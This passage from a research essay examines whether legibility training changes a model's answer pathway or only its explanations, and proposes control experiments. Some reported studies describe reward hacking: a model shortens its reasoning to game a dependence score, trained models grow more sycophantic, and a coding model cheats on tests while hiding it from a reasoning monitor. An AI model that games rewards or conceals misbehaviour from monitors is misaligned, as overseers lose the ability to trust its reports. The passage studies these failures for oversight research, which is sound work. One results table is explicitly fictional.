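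The gains partly transferred to cues and datasets not used in training. They mostly didn't extend to cues against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Another model's score rose only from 53% to 57% for these cues, but from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer.

Hase and Potts also tried broader changes to the question, such as replacing "most" with "least". The simulator's accuracy then improved by only about 2 points, perhaps partly because the model couldn't tell which changes its reasoning should prepare the simulator for. In a separate test, they put the cue only in the comparison question, so the model had to describe in advance how a cue would affect it. It guessed which cue to discuss.

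### Whether only the text changed

The answer-only simulator's score stayed about the same in all four experiments with cues, so Hase and Potts conclude that the gains came from changes in the reasoning rather than the answers. They draw the same conclusion for two of the four experiments with broader changes. In the other two, on ethics and law, the answer-only simulator also improved, so the model's answers had become easier to predict without the reasoning.

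The flat score shows that the gain couldn't be obtained from the answers alone, but the answers may still have changed. For example, a cue might change the model's answers to 30 of 100 questions before training and to a different 30 afterwards. A simulator that sees only the answers could get the same score both times if it detects few of these changes.

Other measurements suggest that the answers didn't change much. Accuracy usually moved by no more than 1 or 2 points, and cues influenced the larger models' answers about as often as before. But Hase and Potts had taken steps to keep the answers stable. For the experiments with cues, they added 80% of the comparison questions to the training data, together with the model's existing reasoning and answers. The result therefore shows that developers can improve disclosure while keeping answers roughly the same, but we can't tell from it whether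 answers would have stayed the same with the legibility loss alone.

The loss also affected the answers directly, because it rewards y⁺ along with r⁺. The answer-only simulator usually goes wrong when a cue has changed the answer, so the reasoning can help in these cases and R is large. Hase and Potts point out that a large R therefore also encourages the model to follow the cue. They set it to 5, which kept the rate roughly constant in large models, and warn that higher values can raise the rate. A constant rate may therefore hide opposing pressures on the answers.

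Even if every answer had stayed the same, the monitor's score would not show whether the answers depend on the new text. A model could write "I will defer to the professor" because the same internal signal produces both that sentence and the answer. The sentence would be true and the simulator would predict well from it, but deleting it wouldn't change the answer. The model could instead have begun to use the sentence when choosing its answer, and the monitor's score would be the same.

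The experiments with cues give good evidence that the displayed reasoning became more faithful about those cues, but little evidence about whether the output pathway changed. The improvement is valuable to someone who wants to know whether a cue influenced an answer, whether or not the pathway changed.

### Rewarding dependence on the reasoning

Other methods reward a model for depending on what it writes. *Making Reasoning Matter (2024)*, an early example, used mediation analysis to measure how much a question affects the answer directly and how much it does so through the reasoning. It also introduced a training method called FRODO. Later methods included a measure of dependence in the reward for reinforcement learning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues added one such measure, CIR, to the reward for a correct answer. This raised CIR while accuracy stayed similar, and the reasoning contained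 more of the intermediate steps needed for the task.

However, a model can increase such a score in unhelpful ways. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on two kinds of puzzle, using several measures of dependence as rewards. With CIR as a reward, the average reasoning shrank to 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 when they rewarded only correct answers, and only 30% of it explicitly derived the answer. They suggest that the model was exploiting the test. If the reasoning contains little information and the model more or less guesses at the end, cutting the text short at any point is likely to change the guess.

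Another reward measured whether errors inserted into the reasoning changed the answer. A model that never checks its work follows these errors more often, and training reduced checking. The share of reasoning that contained a self-correction was 12%, compared with 18% under the ordinary reward. Both rewards were meant to strengthen the link between reasoning and answer, but a model could satisfy them by reasoning worse.

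*CRoS* therefore proposes scrambling the order of the steps without changing their content:

F = ℓ(s) − average of ℓ(s̃)

Here, s is the original reasoning, s̃ is a scrambled version, and ℓ is the average log probability per token of the original answer. Among correct responses, those with a higher F receive more reward. The table compares results on new puzzles and how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. Sycophancy is the tendency to follow hints.

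| Reward | Accuracy on new puzzles | Hints acknowledged | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.0% | 20.2% | 0.106 |
| Correct answers only | 41.8% | 18.8% | 0.139 |
| Plus CIR | 34.2% | 10.7% | 0.191 |
| Plus inserted errors | 43.0% | 16.1% | 0.159 |
| Plus scrambled steps | 46.8% | 34.0% | 0.218 |

The low accuracy with CIR seems to contradict the findings of Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, but the two studies used different models and tasks. On the puzzles used in training, the CIR model in *CRoS* was only 2 points less accurate than the one rewarded for correct answers alone.

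The scrambling reward performed best on accuracy and disclosure, but it also produced the most sycophancy. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that models that rely more on their written reasoning are more easily swayed by it. Basu and Chakraborty also found more sycophancy in models whose answers depended heavily on individual steps. Greater sycophancy makes the rise in acknowledged hints harder to interpret, because hints changed more answers after training and the additional cases may have been easier to acknowledge.

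A more basic limitation is that a frozen copy of the original model calculates F. The score therefore measures how much the order of the steps matters to the original model, not to the one being trained. The trained model could learn to write text whose order matters to the frozen copy while computing its own answers directly from the question. Goodfire proposed using a frozen copy to stop a model from raising its reward by rotating its activations. A frozen copy would help with that here too, but it also prevents the reward from detecting whether the trained model uses the reasoning it writes.

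Scrambling can also miss real dependence. If a model works out the prices of three items on separate lines and then adds them, reordering those lines doesn't change the total, even though the total depends on all three.

### When rewards for answers and reasoning conflict

Developers may also reward the wording of the reasoning directly. *Truthful or Fabricated?* reports that training on human preferences can make explanations less faithful, because the reward model scores how appropriate an explanation is without information about how the trained model reached its answer. The paper proposes giving the reward model an attribution that shows what caused the answer. This reduced misleading explanations in controlled tests.

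A 2026 framework from other researchers predicts when rewards for the reasoning text will do harm. It separates the output reward, which depends only on the final answer, from the reasoning reward, which depends only on the text before it. The prediction depends on whether text that earns a high reasoning reward can also describe the computation needed for a high output reward.

The reward for a model's output and the reward for its written reasoning are in conflict if the model can't earn both while reasoning openly. Suppose a coding model is rewarded for passing a set of tests, and the easiest way to pass is to cheat. If a monitor penalises any mention of cheating in the reasoning, the model can earn both rewards by cheating without writing about it. Rewarding reasoning for looking clean can therefore remove the evidence of misbehaviour without stopping it.

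The rewards are orthogonal if some text can earn the reward for the reasoning and still be true. For example, a model that is about to cheat can earn a reward for writing in capital letters by writing "I AM GOING TO CHEAT". The rewards are aligned if writing the rewarded text also leads the model to compute better answers, as when developers reward each correct step of a proof.

The researchers tested this in two settings. In one, a monitor looked for reasoning about inserting a hidden weakness into code. In the other, it looked for reasoning about the state of a coin after a series of flips. Conflicting rewards made the reasoning much less useful to the monitor. For example, a length penalty led the model to use abbreviations that obscured what it was tracking. With orthogonal and aligned rewards, the reasoning stayed easy to monitor. Conflicting rewards were also harder for models to satisfy,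 which may explain why some earlier experiments that should have encouraged hidden reasoning did not produce it.

The framework assumes that the reasoning already contains the important steps before training begins. This was not true of many tasks that Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tested, where the model could answer just as well without reasoning. On such tasks, rewarding the text could improve it without affecting the answer, even if the rewards didn't conflict.

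Counterfactual simulation training looks orthogonal under this framework, because an admission such as "I followed the professor" can be true and still earn the reward. Rewards for dependence are harder to classify, because they measure how the text affects the answer, not just the text itself. The framework also predicts that aligned rewards will make reasoning easier to monitor. That prediction remains untested, because the reasoning in these experiments was already easy to monitor and stayed that way.

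## Tests that could tell the two cases apart

Many of the experiments described so far lack a comparison that would distinguish a changed output pathway from a display channel. Developers could make these comparisons by training four models from the same starting weights and running the same tests on each.

Suppose the model is a garment classifier with ten reserved units in a middle layer. The developers want each unit to score a named concept, such as "has sleeves". Later layers can use these units but don't have to. The developers train all four models on the same images in the same order.

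- The legibility model trains on the task loss plus a loss for wrong concept scores in the reserved units.
- The placebo model trains in the same way, except that the developers first shuffle the concept labels among the images.
- The fine-tuned control trains for just as long on the task loss alone.
- The blocked model trains like the fine-tuned control, but with a separate explainer attached. The explainer reads the middle layer and learns to predict the concepts, and its gradient updates only its own weights.

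If the fine-tuned control differs from the starting model, extra training is responsible. Any further difference in the placebo model comes from adding an extra loss, regardless of its content. This effect accounted for the whole accuracy gain in the VQA experiments with random regions. A consistent difference between the legibility model and the placebo model is therefore the best evidence that the concepts mattered. Shuffled labels are not perfectly neutral, though, because the network can't predict them from the image, so their loss may keep changing the weights long after the real concept loss has levelled off. Developers should report the size of the gradients from both losses.

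### Blocking the gradient

The training software blocks the gradient by treating the middle layer's activations as fixed numbers when it trains the explainer, so the explainer can only be a display channel. If it predicts the concepts as well as the legibility model does, accurate concept scores are not evidence that the pathway changed.

An explainer can become more elaborate without changing the model it explains. In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) froze classifiers that judge images together with text, such as whether a meme is offensive, and trained a small language model to write explanations from a classifier's internal activations. Given the explainer's output, a copy of the classifier's final layers had to produce the same answer as the classifier, and respond in the same way when activations were swapped in both models. This resembles interchange intervention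 training, but it fits the explainer to the classifier, so any gain in faithfulness comes from improving the explanation.

Letting the gradient through can hurt performance for reasons unrelated to legibility. The vision system in *FoAViS* (2026) has an extra output that determines where it looks next. When that output's gradient reached the shared layers, performance on the main task fell on all four datasets, and blocking the gradient prevented the drop. Occasional large updates in directions unrelated to the main task probably caused it.

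Even when the block stops all gradients between the explainer and the classifier, the explainer can still affect the classifier's training. Training software often limits the length of the whole gradient and shrinks all its parts by the same factor when it is too long. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the task gradient has a length of 0.6. Alone, the task gradient would shrink to 0.5. If the explainer's gradient has a length of 0.8, the total length is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, so the software halves both parts and the task gradient shrinks to 0.3. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) reports this kind of coupling between two outputs that shared no weights. Training them separately gave almost identical results, so the coupling was harmless in that case.

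Developers can check for leaks by comparing the blocked model with the fine-tuned control. With the same random seed, the two should give exactly the same answers. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026) includes a similar check. Its experiment removed parts of a language model's gradient without changing the model's ordinary computation. When the modified code removed nothing, it reproduced normal training exactly.

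A saliency map has no blocked version because it has no separate explainer to attach. The nearest substitute is a second network trained to produce the desired maps.

### What each test predicts

The table compares the legibility model with the placebo model and the fine-tuned control.

| Test | If the output pathway changed | If only the display changed | How the test can mislead | Access needed |
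|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the explanation by hand | The answer moves to match, more than in the controls | The answer stays the same | Backups hide a real effect, or an unnatural value creates a false one | Activations |
| Cut the explanation branch | Accuracy falls further than in the controls | Accuracy stays the same | Other components take over, or the cut disrupts unrelated steps | Activations |
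| Swap internals between inputs | The answer follows the swapped explanation | Only the explanation changes | Swapping shared layers moves both without any link between them | Activations |
| Edit the input | Different edits now change the answer | The same edits matter as before | Two pathways respond alike to every edit tried | Outputs |
| Compare internals before and after training | The parts behind the answer change more than in the controls | Only the parts behind the explanation change | The analysis picks different descriptions of one mechanism | Weights and activations |
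| Apply a new explanation method | The new method also shows the change | Only the method used in training shows it | Both methods have the same blind spot | Depends on the method |

An experimenter can get the clearest prediction about the answer by setting one concept by hand, such as changing "has sleeves" from yes to no. To cut the whole branch, the experimenter replaces all ten units with their average values over other images. The same replacement in the blocked model's explainer must leave every answer unchanged, so if any answer changes, there is a mistake in the experiment. If the cut doesn't change the legibility model's answers either, the experimenter should repeat it while holding suspected backup components at their normal values.

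Swapping activations between questions uses values that occur naturally, and it can also show whether an answer and its explanation rely on the same steps. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if someone removed a hint. One version also had a penalty for departing from the original model's answers. They copied activations from one question into another, one location at a time, and measured how much each copy changed the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 with the penalty and 0.527 without it.

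A display channel could also produce a high correlation. If the explanation and the answer both depend on the same early layers, changing those layers changes both, even when the explanation has no effect on the answer. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter has to swap only the units that carry the explanation and leave the rest unchanged.

Unlike several studies of self-reports, Guo and colleagues measured the model's behaviour again after training. The training labels described the original model, but some of its answers changed during training. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the explanations of the model with the penalty matched its new behaviour 79% of the time on multiple-choice questions, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the original model better. The penalty seems to have helped the explanations stay consistent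 with the answers as they changed, but this doesn't show that the answers came to depend on the explanations.

### Evidence about one particular variable

An intervention can change an output simply because it disturbs the network. In September 2026, Eftekharizadeh proposed a standard of evidence to deal with this. Researchers should repeat each intervention with a control that is as similar as possible but carries no information about the variable in question, and count only the difference:

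specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

The experiments used multiple-choice questions that included a sentence saying a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models then explained their answers, most mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. The experiments tested whether the hint still affected the computation behind those explanations.

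| Apparent evidence | Another explanation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | They matter for writing any text | Random components of the same kind and layer | 1.85 times the control's effect, where the rule required 2 |
| Activations copied from the answering run change the explanation | Any foreign activations would | Activations from a run with a different hint | 0.194 for the original hint, 0.189 for the different one |
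| Editing a direction that encodes the hint changes the explanation | The fitting procedure finds disruptive directions | A direction fitted to scrambled hint labels | In the strongest case, the control had 61 to 76% of the effect |

The rule for the last kind of evidence required the control's share of the effect to be reliably below half. Being able to read the hint easily from the activations was not enough. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted directions accounted for about 95% of the relevant variation, but erasing them moved the explanation only 0.28% as far as changing the hint did. The real direction still clearly beat a random direction with realistic geometry, so the random direction would have been too weak a control.

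A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the standard for one type of edit. Eftekharizadeh then found that the real edits were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one, so this difference in size could explain the result.

Under the standard, a failed test means that a variable's effect is "not established", not that the variable has no effect. That seems right here, because these edits changed one direction at one position and would have missed a more complicated pathway. Switching the hint also changed whether it agreed with the answer the model had to explain, so even a clear success would not have separated the effect of that agreement from the effect of which option the hint named.

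In the garment classifier, the matching control is an edit of the same size along a direction fitted to scrambled concept labels. It tests whether the effect of editing a finished network is specific to the concept. The placebo model is still needed to test whether the concept labels mattered in training.

### Counterfactual inputs and CHIVE

Editing a model's inputs can show what its answers depend on without looking inside the network. For the garment classifier, the obvious edit is to change the coloured square and leave the garment alone. If the legibility loss made the classifier rely less on the square, this edit should change fewer answers in the legibility model than in the placebo model. With most models, however, nobody knows in advance which edits to try.

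Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated the search. Their system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of many prompts and has a language model look for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt in each and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge scores how well the results support the agent's explanation. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. With the parameters renamed a and b, it did so in 1 of 30, so the original names apparently caused the mistake.

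Each experiment becomes a claim that a certain edit changes a certain behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved it by at most 15. Developers could run the same edits on all four models. A changed pathway would be suggested if renaming the parameters changed the behaviour of the placebo model but not the legibility model. Karvonen and colleagues say their explanations concern behaviour and not internal computation, so CHIVE can't detect a new pathway that gives the same answers.

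They also used the claims to test three tools that read activations, including the natural language autoencoders described earlier. An AI system that saw a conversation and a tool's output predicted the effects of edits no better than one that saw only the conversation. The outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely linked them as cause and effect. The autoencoders' outputs made the link explicit for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. In a summary for Anthropic, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive evidence only.

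Claims from CHIVE can also serve as training data. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing a user's opinion would change its answer. After training on these claims, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the answer did change and 9% of those where it did not, although the training had not targeted questions of this kind. But Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same number of claims about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, so the ability does not require access to Qwen's internals.

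In another version of this training, a penalty kept Qwen's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. The penalty did not improve Qwen's predictions, but Karvonen and colleagues suggest that developers could use it to add self-explanation to a finished model without changing its behaviour.

### Comparing internals before and after training

Tests should compare the legibility model with one trained without the legibility objective, because structure found in the first may not come from that training. Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025) show why in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*. They trained image classifiers to score how much each patch of a picture supported the answer. They then estimated each attention head's effect on the classification loss and on the explanation loss, and correlated the two sets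 of estimates.

The average correlation over ten datasets was 0.49 in models trained to explain and 0.54 in models trained only to classify, a difference no larger than chance would explain. In a larger type of model, the correlation was 0.90 both with and without explanation training. These results don't show that the training tied the explanations to the answers, because the overlap was also present without it, probably because both outputs used the same earlier layers. The training could still have changed the pathway, since the correlation could stay the same if both sets of heads changed together.

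They also subtracted the weights of a classifier trained without explanations from those of one trained with them, and added the difference to classifiers for other datasets, which then produced better explanations. The part of the difference in the last six of the twelve layers produced 84% of the improvement on one measure, while the part in the first six produced almost none by itself. Neither part changed average accuracy by more than 0.3 points. This looks more like a display built from existing features than a new way of classifying, although steady accuracy is only weak evidence that the computation behind the labels stayed the same.

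The fine-tuned control matters especially for this test, as it did in Zhang's pruning experiment. Any comparison of circuits also needs the earlier checks for matched fidelity and interchangeability.

A new explanation method should differ in kind from the one used in training. For the garment classifier, a method that hides parts of the image is a good choice because it directly measures changes in the output. If the new method finds nothing, developers should check that it can detect a known change, since the tools in the CHIVE experiments failed even when an edit had a large effect.

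### Benchmarks with planted computations

All these tests can mislead, so it makes sense to try them first on networks whose computation researchers already know. InterpBench, a benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, contains 86 small transformers trained to implement known circuits. The circuits in 85 of them come from simple programs, and the remaining transformer performs a version of the name task. A researcher can therefore count how many of the true circuit's connections a method finds and how many false ones it adds.

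A planted circuit may be unusual in ways that affect the results. Gupta and colleagues trained their models until they matched the programs perfectly on validation data, which left very small gradients and may explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. Replacing the activations of components outside the circuits with averages had no effect, but setting some of them to zero did. Those components might therefore contribute to the computation, although many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. Each model also has only one small circuit, so a method's success on these models is weak evidence that it would work on a large language model.

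The most useful benchmark for legibility losses would have pairs of models that give the same answers and explanations, where only one model uses its explanation. The training method behind InterpBench could probably produce them. Developers would train one model to change its answer to match a swapped-in explanation, and penalise the other whenever a swap changes its answer. A test that couldn't tell these two models apart would be unlikely to work on larger ones. Zhong and colleagues similarly argue that a method that struggles with their planted decision rules, which are a favourable setting, is unlikely to succeed in a real audit.

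Passing such a test would be less informative, because the way researchers plant a behaviour affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small language models harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. An activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, helped an investigator identify the habit 41.1% of the time. The figure was 16.3% for new models that had learned the habits from the first models' outputs.

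The tools generally worked better when they could compare a model with a version of it from before the training. Developers who use the four-model design will always have a reference model, but people who study a finished commercial model often won't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the field lacks widely accepted benchmarks and that it is unclear whether explanations of a network's mechanisms have an objective ground truth.

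### An invented set of results

The following numbers are fictional. Suppose developers train each of the four garment classifiers five times, with a different random seed each time, and get these averages.

| Measure | Legibility | Placebo | Fine-tuned control | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct concept scores | 92% | 50% | – | 88% |
| Answers that follow swapped concept units | 40% | 13% | 12% | 0% |
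| Accuracy lost by cutting those units, in points | 15 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Accuracy when the square is misleading | 61% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Importance of the garment, from hiding parts of the image | 60% | 54% | 52% | 52% |

For the blocked model, the swaps and cuts apply to the explainer, so they have no effect by construction. Its concept scores are almost as accurate as the legibility model's, so the 92% is hardly evidence of anything beyond a good display. The swaps and cuts are much better evidence that the legibility model uses its concept units. A scrambled edit of the same size changes the answer as predicted 8% of the time, compared with 40% for the real swap, so most of the effect is specific to the concepts.

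When the square is misleading, the legibility model is 9 points more accurate than the fine-tuned control. The placebo model gains 3 points without useful concept labels, so about 6 of the 9 points seem to depend on the content of the labels. Hiding parts of the image gives a similar result.

The averages conceal a large difference between runs. The next table shows how often the answer followed the swapped units.

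| Run | Legibility | Placebo | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 15% | 43 |
| 2 | 55% | 12% | 43 |
| 3 | 14% | 12% | 2 |
| 4 | 52% | 14% | 38 |
| 5 | 21% | 12% | 9 |

The average difference is 27 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 52, which excludes zero. But the average describes none of the runs well. If the developers had decided in advance to count a difference of at least 20 points as a changed pathway and one below 10 as no clear change, runs 1, 2 and 4 would count as changed, and runs 3 and 5 would not.

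During a swap, the concept units indicate one garment while the rest of the network still has information about the original. In runs 1, 2 and 4, the concept units determined the answer slightly more than half the time, so the older pathway remained important. In runs 3 and 5, the legibility loss produced readable scores that mostly did not affect the answer.

The developers could reasonably say that this legibility loss can move part of the output pathway onto the concept units, though not reliably. They couldn't yet say that the units carry only the named concepts. To test that, they could swap the units' scores between different garments with identical concept labels. If the answer changed, the scores would be carrying information beyond those concepts.

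Five runs give only a rough estimate of how often each result occurs. Szablewski and colleagues found little variation when they retrained one set of models with the data in different orders, but their tools could barely detect the habit they were testing for. Developers would need to measure the variation between runs for their own legibility loss.

### What the tests leave open

People who can only query the models can edit inputs and apply explanation methods that hide parts of the input. If the model writes its reasoning as text, some services also let them edit that text and have the model continue from it. Setting, cutting or swapping internal values requires access to activations, and a full comparison of internals also requires the weights. Usually only the developer can train the control models. Given enough access, an outside auditor with just the released model can test whether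 its answers depend on its explanation, but can't tell whether the legibility loss caused the result. The outputs of all four models would help, but they would not distinguish two pathways that compute the same function.

Even with full access, no finite set of tests can rule out every alternative. A network could use its explanation in exactly the cases tested and the old pathway in all others. Such a network becomes less plausible with more tests, especially if training never included them. An old pathway that operates only under rare conditions is a more realistic worry.

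Random testing can put an upper limit on how common those conditions are. If 300 randomly chosen swaps never reveal the old pathway, developers can be about 95% confident that it decides the answer in fewer than 1% of similar cases, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The limit doesn't cover unfamiliar kinds of input, and it holds only if a swap reveals the old pathway whenever that pathway is active.
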